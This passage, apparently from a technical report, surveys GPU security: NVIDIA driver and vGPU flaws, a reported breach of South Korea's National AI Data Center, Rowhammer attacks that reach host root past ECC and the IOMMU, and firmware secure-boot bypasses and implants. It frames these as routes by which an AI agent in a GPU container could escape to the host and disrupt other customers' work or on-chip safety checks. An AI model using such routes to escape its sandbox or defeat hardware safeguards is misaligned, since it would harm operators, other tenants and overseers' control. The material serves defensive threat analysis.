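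NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software, vGPU, divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines. Its Virtual GPU Manager runs on the hypervisor's side and handles requests from the driver in every guest. If it mishandles one, a customer who controls a single virtual machine may reach the layer that runs all the others. GCVE lists such a flaw from 2025, CVE-2025-23284, in which a malicious guest could write past the end of a buffer and possibly run code. CISA rated its potential technical impact as total. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for October of that year includes another, in which a guest could make the manager use an uninitialized pointer. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* records a use-after-free in the same component that could also lead to code execution. NVIDIA released fixes for all three. These flaws don't affect a server that gives each virtual machine a whole GPU, because it doesn't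 need the manager.

The categories overlap because NVIDIA uses some of the same code in several products. AhnLab lists the Linux driver, the vGPU guest driver and the Virtual GPU Manager among the products affected by CVE-2026-24187, the use-after-free from May. A single programming mistake can therefore threaten the isolation of a program on one server and of a virtual machine on another.

Firmware flaws are the only ones in the table directly relevant to the third condition. The chip's firmware accepts commands from the driver, much as the driver accepts requests from programs, and both can mishandle what they receive. An attacker normally has to take over the driver before trying to exploit a firmware flaw.

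### The bulletin of September 2026

On September 30, 2026, NVIDIA published a security bulletin covering 114 flaws. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that 98 of them were in the display driver, which is NVIDIA's name for its ordinary GPU driver, even on server chips that never drive a screen. Of these, 63 were rated high in severity and 35 medium. The affected components included the kernel layer and firmware. The flaws were of familiar types: out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free, arithmetic overflow, faulty access control, and type confusion. Their possible effects ranged from a crash to running code with higher privileges.

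The other 16 flaws were in the vGPU software. WinFuture's *Nvidia stellt wichtigen Sicherheits-Patch für ältere GeForce-GPUs bereit* (2026) lists 76 high-severity and 37 medium-severity flaws for the whole bulletin, which leaves 13 high and two medium for vGPU. The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-47574, was the only one that NVIDIA rated critical. It scored 9.9 and affected the Virtual GPU Manager on Linux, which put the boundary between guests and the hypervisor at risk. NVIDIA released corrected versions along with the bulletin, including Windows drivers 616.56, 610.88 and 582.78 and equivalents for Linux. The fixes also covered cards based on the 2014 Maxwell design, whose regular support had ended a year earlier. NVIDIA plans to keep issuing security fixes for these cards until October 2028.

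The October 2025 bulletin had covered six flaws and the May 2026 bulletin had covered 14. Better tools for finding flaws, including AI models, are a more likely explanation for the increase to 114 than a sudden collapse in the quality of NVIDIA's code. NVIDIA also issues several bulletins a year and can group its fixes as it likes, so the increase doesn't show that the driver became many times more dangerous within a year. If better tools are the reason, most of the 114 flaws had been in the code for some time, and anyone who installed the update was safer in October than in August. But attackers have the same tools, and a driver in which people found 98 flaws at once probably contains more, so it matters a great deal how fast operators install the fixes.

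A later bulletin, dated November 24, covered ten flaws in software for Jetson and IGX, NVIDIA's small computers for robots and industrial machines. The worst, a memory overflow in a video-processing toolkit, scored 9.8, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026). NVIDIA has fixed these flaws too, and they have little bearing on data center accelerators.

### The breach at NHN Cloud

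For years, NVIDIA fixed most publicly reported flaws in its data-center GPUs before any known attack. heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* found no reports of attacks on the October 2025 flaws, and CISA's August 2025 assessments of the two GCVE entries list no exploitation. In 2023, however, the chip designer Arm reported signs of limited, targeted attacks on a use-after-free flaw in the driver for its Mali GPUs, which are used in phones. A user without privileges could exploit the flaw to reach memory the driver had released. Arm fixed it as well. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reported that researchers had taken full control of a host in the laboratory by first flipping bits in a workstation card's memory.

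In December 2026, NHN Cloud, a subsidiary of the South Korean internet company NHN, said that an intruder had used a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to break into the country's National AI Data Center, which NHN Cloud runs in Gwangju. Faisal (2026) writes in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* that the center opened in October 2023, serves about 200 institutions and commercial clients, and added NVIDIA's B300 GPUs in August 2026.

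The first known attempt came at about 5:25 a.m. on November 29. NHN Cloud confirmed the breach on December 5 and told the public a day later, according to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach*. Sina's *英伟达GPU，被曝存在安全漏洞* (2026), which carries an account from China's state broadcaster, also dates the public notice to December 6, though some Korean coverage gives December 7. The intruder had about six days before the company confirmed the breach. Spider's Web's *Wielki włam hakerów do państwowego centrum* (2026) notes that Korean rules then required the company to inform the Korea Internet and Security Agency within 24 hours, which it did.

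The company said the attacker got into a container at the Gwangju site by exploiting a vulnerability in certain NVIDIA GPU drivers. Investigators later found malicious code on some of the hypervisors. *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean business daily Herald Business, adds that some customers' virtual servers on an affected hypervisor showed traces of communication with outside systems. According to Faisal, NHN Cloud said the breach had exposed the content of services on those servers, but that it had not confirmed any leak of personal information.

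The company blocked the outside addresses involved, isolated the machines that the intruder had passed through, installed patches and replaced credentials. It also suspended an operations-management tool that showed signs of compromise. It began notifying affected customers individually, opened a channel for compensation claims, and asked customers to search their network records back to November 29. It apologized and promised a thorough investigation of the cause.

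As of December 7, NHN Cloud had not named the driver version or given a CVE number, so outsiders could not match the flaw to an entry in NVIDIA's bulletins or tell which update fixes it. The flaw's class and the privileges it required are unknown for the same reason. KBY Technologies was still waiting that day for NHN Cloud or NVIDIA to identify the driver. Spider's Web repeats a claim that NHN Cloud was running an old driver without the available fixes, but presents it as unconfirmed. NHN Cloud says it installed patches afterwards, which is consistent with the claim but does not prove it, because the company has not said what the patches were for.

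NHN Cloud's description of the entry is also odd. It says the intruder got in through a driver flaw, but such flaws normally help a program escape a container. Programs reach a GPU driver through device files on the machine, not over the internet, so the intruder probably already had some access. A rented account, a stolen login or a weakness in a customer's application could have provided it. NHN Cloud may have described several steps as one in its notice.

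The largest gap in the published account is how the attacker got from the container to the hypervisors. KBY Technologies suggests, as its own interpretation, that the attacker could also have used the driver flaw to escape the container through the shared kernel. That is plausible if the containers and the hypervisor ran on the same kernel. The suspended management tool and revoked credentials are also consistent with the intruder taking an administrator's access and using it to log in to the hypervisors. In that case, the intruder would have used the driver flaw to start the intrusion and stolen credentials to do most of the damage. The published facts don't settle which of these happened, so it is unsafe to cite the breach as proof that a driver flaw alone can defeat a hypervisor. NHN Cloud has not linked the breach to the Container Toolkit, although its notice mentions both a container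 and an NVIDIA flaw.

The attacker remains unidentified, and none of the reports attributes the breach to an AI agent or a named group. Spider's Web says that AI helps criminals find weak points more efficiently, but this is a comment on the general trend, not a finding about Gwangju. The breach still matters for the second condition because an agent in a GPU container would start from much the same place as this intruder apparently did. It is the best real case so far of someone getting from there to the layer beneath other customers' machines, though a fuller report from NHN Cloud could make this evidence considerably stronger or weaker.

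### From the host to the chip

The bulletins alone are enough evidence that the second condition is realistic. NVIDIA has repeatedly fixed flaws that a low-privilege program might have used to gain kernel privileges, and other flaws have made it possible to bypass the driver entirely. A defender should assume that a skilled attacker who can run code next to a GPU will sometimes gain control of the host.

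An intruder who controls the host still does not control the chip's firmware, because of the signature checks. No flaw in the driver, the toolkit or the vGPU software gives the intruder NVIDIA's signing key, which is not on the server, or changes the permanent code in the chip that begins the checks. In the Gwangju case, investigators reported malicious code only on hypervisors, and none of the accounts mentions altered GPU firmware.

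A signature proves that the firmware came from NVIDIA and hasn't been changed since, but signed firmware can still contain flaws, and the September bulletin included some. An attacker who already controlled the driver might exploit such a flaw while the firmware was running, without replacing any file. Many of these flaws would only crash a processor on the chip or leak some of its data, and a count by severity doesn't show whether any would let an attacker run code there. If one did, the attacker would probably have to repeat the attack after each reset, which they could do for as long as they controlled the host.

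## Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

The flaws described in NVIDIA's bulletins are mistakes in code, which NVIDIA can correct, but Rowhammer is a fault in the memory chips. Repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows. A program needs only ordinary permission to use a GPU to cause these flips. Five studies in 2025 and 2026 advanced the attack from flipping a handful of bits to taking full control of the host, which makes it another way to meet the second condition.

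### How reading one row can change another

A GPU's memory, like an ordinary computer's, is DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the hardware has to refresh each row of cells before its bits fade. It does this every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, the kind of GDDR in which researchers have found the Rowhammer fault.

A memory chip has to activate a whole row to read any part of it. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, explains that this disturbs the neighboring rows electrically and makes their cells leak charge faster. A single activation does no harm, but after thousands within one refresh period, a weak cell can lose enough charge to flip the bit it stores. Researchers have known of the effect since 2012, and it has become easier to cause as manufacturers have packed smaller cells closer together. The first flips appeared after about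 139,000 activations in DDR3, an older type of computer memory, and after about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. In the GDDR6 cards that Hu and colleagues tested, the typical figure was about 11,000.

Memory permissions don't prevent Rowhammer attacks. The GPU's memory management unit checks the address in each request, but a hammering program requests only addresses it is allowed to read. Those reads can corrupt data in an adjacent row, which may belong to another program.

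An attacker gains the most by flipping bits in the page tables, the driver's address maps, which NVIDIA GPUs keep in the same memory as every program's data. Suppose an entry points a program to block 8, which is 1000 in binary. If the second bit flips, the entry becomes 1100, and the program's next request goes to block 12. The memory management unit allows this because it enforces whatever the page tables contain. If block 12 holds part of the page tables, the program can rewrite its own permissions and then read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

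Most bit flips are of no use to an attacker. Hu and colleagues found that about 9 percent of theirs were in exploitable positions, so the number of flips an attack produces is a fair guide to how practical it is. Manufacturers build in a defense called target row refresh, which detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbors early. Researchers have repeatedly defeated it, first in computer memory and since 2025 in GPUs.

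### What error correction can and cannot repair

The standard second defense is ECC, which stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can repair small errors. As a simple example, suppose the memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. These are the only two valid words, and they differ in four places, so the code's minimum distance is four. When the hardware reads back any other word, it looks for the valid word that differs from it in the fewest places.

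| Bits flipped in 0000 | Example | Places that differ from 0000 | Places that differ from 1111 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | 1 | 3 | The hardware restores 0000, correctly |
| Two | 0011 | 2 | 2 | A tie, so the hardware reports an error that it can't repair |
| Three | 0111 | 3 | 1 | The hardware "restores" 1111, which is wrong |

If three bits flip, the hardware wrongly flips a fourth and records a successful repair. Any program that reads the data gets the wrong value with no warning.

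Real memory uses more efficient codes, designed to correct one flipped bit and detect two. NVIDIA hasn't published its own, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, infer from their experiments that the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, keeps one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. In a larger code, three flips don't always cause a false repair, because some combinations are still detected as errors. ECC works well against stray faults because two rarely hit the same 16 bytes by chance, but Rowhammer can cause so many flips that two or more do.

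ECC also slows the GPU and takes up some of its memory, so many owners leave it off. For GPUs with GDDR memory, *GPUBreach* reports a slowdown of up to 10 percent and a loss of about 6 percent of memory capacity. It also identifies two cloud providers that rented out workstation cards with ECC off by default.

### From eight flips to control of the host

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, reported the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They produced eight bit flips across four of the 384 memory banks in an RTX A6000. A bank is a group of rows in a memory chip. The attacker needed to run an ordinary program on a GPU that a victim was also using. Flipping bits in the victim's model cut its accuracy from 80 percent to below 1 percent, according to The Hacker News (2025).

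A single bit flip can do so much damage because models store their weights in a form of scientific notation. In the common 16-bit format, flipping the exponent's top bit can multiply a small weight by 65,536, and the result then dominates everything the model computes from it.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 with a security notice. The company said the risk varied with the memory device, platform and settings, and recommended turning on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covered workstation and data-center products from the Volta generation to Blackwell. Including so many products was a precaution, since the study had shown flips only on the A6000. The advice was sound for the attack as it was at the time, because ECC repairs single bit flips.

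Eight bit flips on one card could have been a fluke, so Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards. They found flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s but on none of the eight RTX 6000 Ada cards, which are one generation newer. The vulnerable cards had from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte of memory tested.

They then showed, on one of the A6000s with ECC off, that a program without privileges could read and write all of the host's memory as well as the GPU's. The final stage took about a minute. Finding a usable bit flip might take an attacker an hour or two, because this card produced about seven flips an hour, of which perhaps one in 11 was usable. The attack used the same class of flaw as GPUHammer, but it crossed the boundary between an ordinary program and the host's kernel.

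*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, reached much the same result and extended it to the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card. Tom's Hardware reports a total of 1,171 bit flips on the RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000. They too turned a single flip into root privileges (full administrator rights) on the host.

Both attacks needed the IOMMU, which limits which host memory a device can access, to be off. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in the computer's startup settings. An operator could stop either attack on the host by turning it on. Turning on ECC could also have corrected the single bit flips behind both attacks.

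GPUBreach, made public on April 3, 2026, bypassed the first of these defenses. On an RTX A6000 with ECC off, an unprivileged program gained root on the host while the IOMMU was on. The IOMMU has to let a GPU write to the memory it shares with its driver, and the driver trusted some of the data there. Once the attackers controlled the GPU's memory, they could corrupt that data and make the driver damage the kernel's memory. The result applies to GPUs connected directly to a host, including those that several containers share. The researchers did not focus on virtual GPUs.

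They also demonstrated attacks confined to the GPU. They read secret keys from an NVIDIA encryption library and weights from a language model. They also cut the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80 percent to zero by changing one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library in GPU memory.

The team reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. Google paid a bug bounty of $600, which is very little for an attack that gives root access. The paper doesn't give Google's reasons, but the attack depended on a setting that a cloud provider can change. ECC still stopped every attack that anyone had shown on a GPU, but Hu and colleagues warned that this wouldn't last long, because researchers had already defeated ECC in ordinary computer memory.

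### GPUThor and the failure of ECC

The Toronto group proved them right in August 2026 with GPUThor, which flipped bits on four of NVIDIA's Ampere-generation workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. On the A6000 it caused about 114,000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer, 18 for GeForge, 45 for GPUBreach and 758 for GDDRHammer. The most vulnerable card came close to the 550,000 that the best attacks on computers cause in DDR4 memory.

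Having so many flips to choose from made the attack much faster. Including the search for a usable flip, the same privilege-escalation exploit on the A6000 took almost 22 hours with the old hammering method and about one minute with the new one.

Multiple flips also began to appear within the same 16 bytes. Across four banks on each card, the researchers counted 387 cases of two flips, which ECC should detect but can't correct, and two cases of three flips. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the two-flip cases and both three-flip cases.

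All of those numbers come from tests with ECC off. The team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which it owned. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that didn't give customers the option. With ECC on, hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one triple flip. As in the 0111 example, the hardware responded to the triple flip by flipping a fourth bit and counted the result as a correction.

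The one silent error happened to fall in a useful position, and the researchers used it to gain root on the host even with the IOMMU on. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were also in useful positions. The GPU halts all its programs about ten milliseconds after a detected error, but the attack could finish within that time if the IOMMU was off.

ECC made the attack much harder. Preparation took about four days, compared with less than a minute without ECC, although the last stage still took under two minutes. The result comes from a single card that the attacker had to itself, but the team tested only four of the card's 384 banks, and the others may well contain more silent errors. The attack would probably have taken less time on the A5000, whose bits flipped three times as readily.

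Crashing the card was easier than controlling it. Each detected error on the A6000 stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it, and the attack caused about one such error an hour. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud server under such an attack would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card flagged itself as defective and eligible for replacement. An agent could cause these errors to disrupt other people's work.

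Press reports mixed up the results of tests with ECC on and tests with ECC off. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says that, with ECC on, the attack gained root on all four cards and caused the 387 double errors. The paper shows root with ECC on only for the A6000, and the 387 errors come from the tests with ECC off. CyberInsider (2026) and The Next Web also report one forced reset every two hours, about half the rate in the paper.

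### NVIDIA's changed advice

The researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on April 29, 2026, and kept it secret at the company's request until August 25. NVIDIA published a new notice on August 21. According to OSG's (2026) summary, ECC alone is no longer a complete defense. NVIDIA now tells owners to turn on both ECC and the IOMMU and to check that the IOMMU is working. It also asks them to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review who shares a GPU with whom. It recommends its data-center products for environments that need more assurance.

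There is no CVE number, because Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM in general, and a driver update alone doesn't fully fix it. According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host. The detected errors support this, since they gave root only with the IOMMU off. But GPUBreach and GPUThor's silent error both reached root with it on, so "limit" is more accurate than "block".

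A fuller fix requires hardware changes. Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error-correcting codes that can handle several bit flips at once, and memory that counts each row's activations so it can refresh neighboring rows before their bits flip. Most owners of existing cards will have to rely on the layered settings in NVIDIA's notice or keep untrusted programs off their cards.

### Which memory showed no flips

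Frontier models mostly run on data-center chips with HBM, and none of the five studies reported a bit flip in HBM. The table covers the cards in GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor, and also draws on a Tom's Hardware report that researchers had also tried GDDR7.

| Memory | Cards with flips | Cards without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000; GeForce RTX 3060 | A10, L4, L40, RTX 3080 Mobile |
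| GDDR6 or GDDR6X (the studies disagree) | None | RTX workstation cards of the Ada generation |
| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| GDDR7 | None | Models not named |
| HBM2 | None | A30 |

Memory type alone doesn't explain which cards are vulnerable. The A10 is an Ampere card with GDDR6, like the four that GPUThor attacked successfully, but it showed no flips. Hu and colleagues class the memory in the RTX 6000 Ada as GDDR6X, while Lin and colleagues group the Ada workstation cards with GDDR6. If Lin and colleagues are right, a newer card can resist these attacks even with GDDR6. OSG still told its members to check their A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, but noted that NVIDIA had not confirmed either as vulnerable.

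The evidence on GDDR7 is particularly thin. The Next Web says that the GPUThor researchers found no bit flips in it, but the researchers list no GDDR7 cards. None of the 25 cards in GDDRHammer used GDDR7 either.

The A100 matters more, because it is a data-center chip that developers have used widely to train large models. The Next Web, citing the security news site BleepingComputer, reported that according to the paper, privilege escalation could still work on the A100. Lin and colleagues did not test an A100. They argue that its ECC is no stronger than the A6000's, so a triple flip, if someone produced one, would get past it in the same way. But they produced no flips at all on the A30, which has HBM and is built on the same chip design as the A100. The paper therefore gives a reason not to rely on the A100's ECC, but no evidence that the A100 is open to this attack. The A100 can also confine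 a detected error to the program that ran into it, which makes crashing the whole GPU harder.

The absence of flips in HBM is only weak evidence that HBM is immune. The GPUThor team tested one HBM card, the A30, and hammered one gigabyte of its memory with methods developed for GDDR6. Lin and colleagues say that the cards without flips may have different built-in defenses, which better methods could overcome. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA says only that the same methods produced no flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. Rowhammer does occur in HBM. Olgun and colleagues measured it in HBM2 chips in a laboratory, in 2023 work that the GPUThor paper cites.

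GPUThor did not test HBM3 or HBM3e, the newer memory types used in GPUs such as the H100 and its successors. These types can have ECC inside the memory chip, which makes flips harder for an attacker to find. Lin and colleagues expect that several simultaneous flips could still defeat this ECC, as has happened in DDR5 computer memory, but they leave the experiment to future work. Attacks on GDDR6 went from producing 16 flips per gigabyte to more than 100,000 on the same model of card in about a year, which is a reason not to be too confident that HBM3 and HBM3e are safe.

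Nobody has publicly shown that Rowhammer works on the kind of accelerator that runs a frontier model. An agent built on such a model might have a vulnerable workstation card in its sandbox, but controlling the sandbox machine would not satisfy the first condition. A smaller open-weight model, however, can run entirely on an RTX A6000 or similar card. If its operator lets it run its own GPU programs on that card, the published attacks are directly relevant to the first two conditions.

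### Firmware and safety mechanisms

The five studies targeted page tables, model weights, secret keys, ordinary library code and the host's memory. None of them reports altering signed firmware or disabling an on-chip safety mechanism. The GPU code that GPUBreach changed belonged to a mathematics library, which lacks the signature check that protects firmware. The same paper treats the GPU System Processor and its firmware as a separate privileged part of the chip.

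The later attacks gained the kernel driver's powers over the GPU and root on the host. Both belong to the second condition. Defeating a safety check in the chip's firmware or circuits would take a further step that none of these papers demonstrates. The researchers were seeking access to memory and root privileges, so their results are little evidence of how hard that step would be.

A flipped bit in a page table disappears when the driver rewrites the table or the card loses power, so an attacker who wanted lasting access would have to leave something on the host or in a component that keeps its contents through a restart.

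## Firmware tampering and implants

Many components of a server store their firmware in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, so an implant there runs every time the component starts. Manufacturers use secure boot to prevent this. A chip with secure boot checks each piece of firmware and runs it only if the chip's maker approved it.

### How secure boot works

For each new firmware version, the manufacturer computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. It signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and ships the firmware, version number and signature together. The chip already contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

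When the chip starts, the root of trust takes three steps:

1. It computes the hash of the firmware and version number it has received.
2. It uses the public key to check that the manufacturer signed exactly that hash.
3. It compares the version number with a counter stored in the chip, and refuses any version older than the counter allows.

Write *F* for the firmware, *v* for its version, *s* for the signature, *K* for the public key, *H* for the hash function and *c* for the counter. The chip runs the firmware only if

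Verify(*K*, *H*(*F*, *v*), *s*) = true and *v* ≥ *c*.

Suppose the counter stands at 7. An unaltered copy of version 8 passes both tests. If one bit of that copy is changed, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches. An unaltered copy of version 6 has a valid signature, but the chip rejects it because 6 is less than 7. This last test is called rollback protection. After an important security fix, the manufacturer raises the counter so that nobody can reinstall the flawed version. Many chips build the counter from fuses that can't be reset once burned, so no software can lower it. The drawback is that owners can't return to an older version if the new one causes trouble.

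Firmware that has passed the test can then check the next piece the same way. On the H100, the separate security chip comes first if the board has one, followed by the GPU's first security processor, the GPU System Processor, and another security processor called SEC2, according to Gu and colleagues, who cite an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's forum. The host's driver controls when the first security processor starts the GPU System Processor, but it can't get a file with a bad signature accepted.

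The rule works only if the private key stays secret, two different images never share a hash, the hash covers all the code that will run, and the checking code has no mistakes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that several manufacturers make the components on each accelerator, so the rule has to hold for more than one company. A safety function in one component's firmware is only as secure as that component's own check.

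### Replacement, exploitation and rollback

An attacker can replace the firmware, exploit a flaw in the genuine firmware while it runs, or reinstall an old version that the manufacturer once signed. These attacks differ in what stops them and how long they last, though news reports tend to call them all "compromised firmware".

| Method | Does secure boot stop it? | Does it survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|
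| Replacing the firmware | Yes, unless the check has a flaw or the attacker has the maker's key | Yes, if the component stores its own firmware |
| Exploiting genuine firmware while it runs | No, because the check came earlier | No, the attacker has to repeat the attack |
| Reinstalling an old signed version | Only if the counter rules that version out | The old version does, but hostile code running in it does not |

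The host supplies the GPU System Processor's firmware at every start, so a hostile version that somehow passed the check would last only as long as it stayed on the host's disk. An operator could remove it by wiping that disk.

Rollback, which means reinstalling an old version that has known flaws, is easy to overlook because every file involved is genuine. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company, warns that attackers have already used old drivers and startup programs to bring back flaws that vendors had fixed. It says they could do the same with microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out its instructions. After one of its drivers accidentally lifted the limit on cryptocurrency mining, NVIDIA applied the same idea as rollback protection by selling revised graphics cards that would not work with that driver.

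### Two implants that attackers used

LoJax was the first known implant to infect a victim's UEFI firmware, which starts a computer before the operating system loads. The security company ESET reported in *LoJax* (2018) that it found the implant while investigating Sednit, a hacking group also known as Fancy Bear, which had targeted government organizations in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe. Each time Windows started, the implant put the group's malware back on the disk, so the infection survived reinstalling Windows and replacing the disk.

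The intruders first needed enough control of Windows to load a kernel driver. They could then write to the firmware's flash memory only if the manufacturer had set its write protection incorrectly or the computer had an old chipset with a known flaw. ESET confirmed one successful installation. The group had used related malware since at least early 2017, and ESET announced the implant in September 2018, so the campaign ran for well over a year before anyone reported its firmware component. The date of the confirmed firmware infection is not publicly known.

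ESET advised owners to turn on Secure Boot, the PC industry's version of the signature check, because the implant had no valid signature. It also advised them to install the latest firmware and to use newer chipsets on important machines. Owners of infected machines had to rewrite the flash memory with a clean image or replace the motherboard.

The second implant, iLOBleed, was in iLO 4, the management controller built into many HPE servers. Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, announced the discovery on December 28, 2021. The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* says attackers had used it to erase the servers of Iranian organizations. Nobody has identified the attackers. According to SecurityWeek, the implant first appeared in 2020, which suggests that it went unreported for at least a year.

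The implant appears to have relied on flaws that were already public. HPE (2022) said it had released a fix in 2017 and that the next generation, iLO 5, was not affected. An attacker therefore needed access to a controller whose owner had missed an update for three years or more. Eclypsium, another firmware security company, explains that the implant blocked later updates while reporting that they had succeeded. An administrator who checked only the displayed version number would have believed the server was clean. This is a practical argument for attestation, in which the evidence about what firmware is running comes from a root of trust that the suspect firmware doesn't control.

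Both implants replaced stored firmware on systems where protection was missing, badly configured or out of date. Neither is evidence that an attacker has defeated a correctly implemented signature check.

### Flaws in the checks themselves

Since 2025, researchers and vendors have disclosed flaws in the checks that control who can log in to a management controller and what firmware a component will accept. Attackers have exploited one of them.

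Eclypsium found an authentication bypass, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, management-controller software from American Megatrends (AMI) that several server makers build into their products. An attacker who could reach the controller's management interface over the network could gain full administrator control without a password, then alter firmware or damage the motherboard. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* gives the flaw's severity as 10 out of 10 and lists products from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo as affected.

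AMI released patches in March 2025, when Eclypsium made the flaw public. On June 25, CISA (2025) added it to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies until July 16 to deal with it. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first management-controller flaw in the catalog. In the listing, CISA doesn't say who exploited the flaw, on which servers, or whether they left an implant.

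Flaws in Supermicro's management controllers show how difficult it can be to get a signature check right. In January 2025, Supermicro fixed CVE-2024-10237, which could have let an attacker install malicious firmware. In September, Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported that Binarly's researchers had bypassed the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. They then bypassed the second round of fixes too. Supermicro released a third round in January 2026, and Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, concludes that it works.

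All five flaws in the series are cases of improper signature verification. The check did not reliably cover all the code that the controller installed, so a valid signature did not guarantee that the firmware was genuine. To exploit one of the flaws, an attacker needed permission to install updates on the controller or had to trick an administrator into installing a malicious file. According to Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, the attacker would then have lasting control of the controller and access to the host's operating system. The last two flaws scored 7.2. MITRE's record of one of them includes a CISA assessment from January 2026 that found no exploitation. Ivanov also tried installing the older, flawed versions on updated controllers, and the new checks rejected them.

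AMD's flaw is the most instructive for accelerators because the mistake was in a processor's permanent code. AMD signs the microcode updates for its processors, and each processor checks the signature before loading an update. Five Google researchers found that they could make processors accept microcode that AMD had never signed. According to Solar Designer (2025), in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, AMD had replaced a proper hash function with a function that is safe only while its key stays secret, and every affected processor had to contain the same key. Anyone who learned the key could make two different updates produce the same hash, which breaks the assumption that different images never do.

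To exploit the flaw in AMD's microcode signature verification, an attacker needed administrator rights on the host. The flaw threatened confidential virtual machines, which AMD's processors are supposed to protect even from the host's administrator. AMD rated its severity 7.2 and warned that these machines could lose their confidentiality and integrity. The flaw affected every generation from Zen 1, which went on sale in 2017, to Zen 5, so it went unreported for about seven years. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats AMD's statement that it had received no reports of the attack in any system.

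Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix in December, and the two companies disclosed the flaw publicly on February 3, 2025. The fix replaces the weak function with a secure hash, but a complete repair needs new startup firmware from each computer's manufacturer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warned as late as April 2026 that updating the operating system alone was not enough. A customer with a confidential virtual machine can use its attestation report to check that the server has the fix. Processors lose loaded microcode when they restart, so an attacker would have had to reload the malicious microcode after each restart.

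### What carries over to accelerators

The management-controller cases apply almost directly to GPU servers, because those servers have management controllers too. NVIDIA says its DGX H100 relies on one. NVIDIA's security team found 18 flaws in AMI's firmware and built nine working exploits for them, and in its tests it could use the controller to turn off the host's Secure Boot. An intruder in the controller can therefore disable host protections that an intruder in a container could not.

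Some GPU boards have their own management controller, separate from the server's. The UAE Cyber Security Council describes CVE-2024-0114, a flaw in the controller on NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards. An attacker who already had administrator access to the server's controller could use the flaw to gain the same access to the board's. The possible results included running code. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in firmware version 1.6.0. The board's controller is physically closer to the GPUs than the server's is, but the GPUs still check the signatures on their own firmware.

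Publicly disclosed flaws in the GPUs' startup firmware (VBIOS) have had milder effects. The same Hopper update fixed CVE-2024-0141, which let a customer with ordinary access to a GPU write to a setting that should have been off limits. The attacker didn't need to control the host, which is unusual for a firmware flaw, but the only listed consequence was denial of service. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a wrong VBIOS setting that could have let an attacker choose an unsafe level of debugging access. This flaw could also lead to denial of service, and its severity score was only 4.2. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025) lists the attack as local, complex and possible with low privileges. It lists the affected firmware versions as those up to 1.7.1 on Hopper systems and 1.2.0 on Blackwell systems, so the remedy is a later version.

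The DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that NVIDIA sells to AI developers, has had more serious flaws. In November 2025, the UAE Cyber Security Council reported a critical flaw, CVE-2025-33187, that could let a privileged user reach protected areas of the machine's main chip and possibly run code there. NVIDIA released an update. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another flaw from August 2026, with a severity score of 8.2. It was an out-of-bounds write in the system firmware that also required privileged access and might lead to code execution. NVIDIA credits the researcher Alex Matrosov with finding it, and lists the updates for owners to install in its security bulletins.

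The DGX Spark flaws resemble the third condition more closely than anything else NVIDIA has publicly disclosed, because an attacker who already controls the host might use them to run code in a protected part of the chip. The flaws are in genuine firmware, so secure boot would not stop an attack that used them, though a restart would end it. They affect a desktop machine that shares only part of its design with a data-center accelerator, and neither record mentions a real attack.

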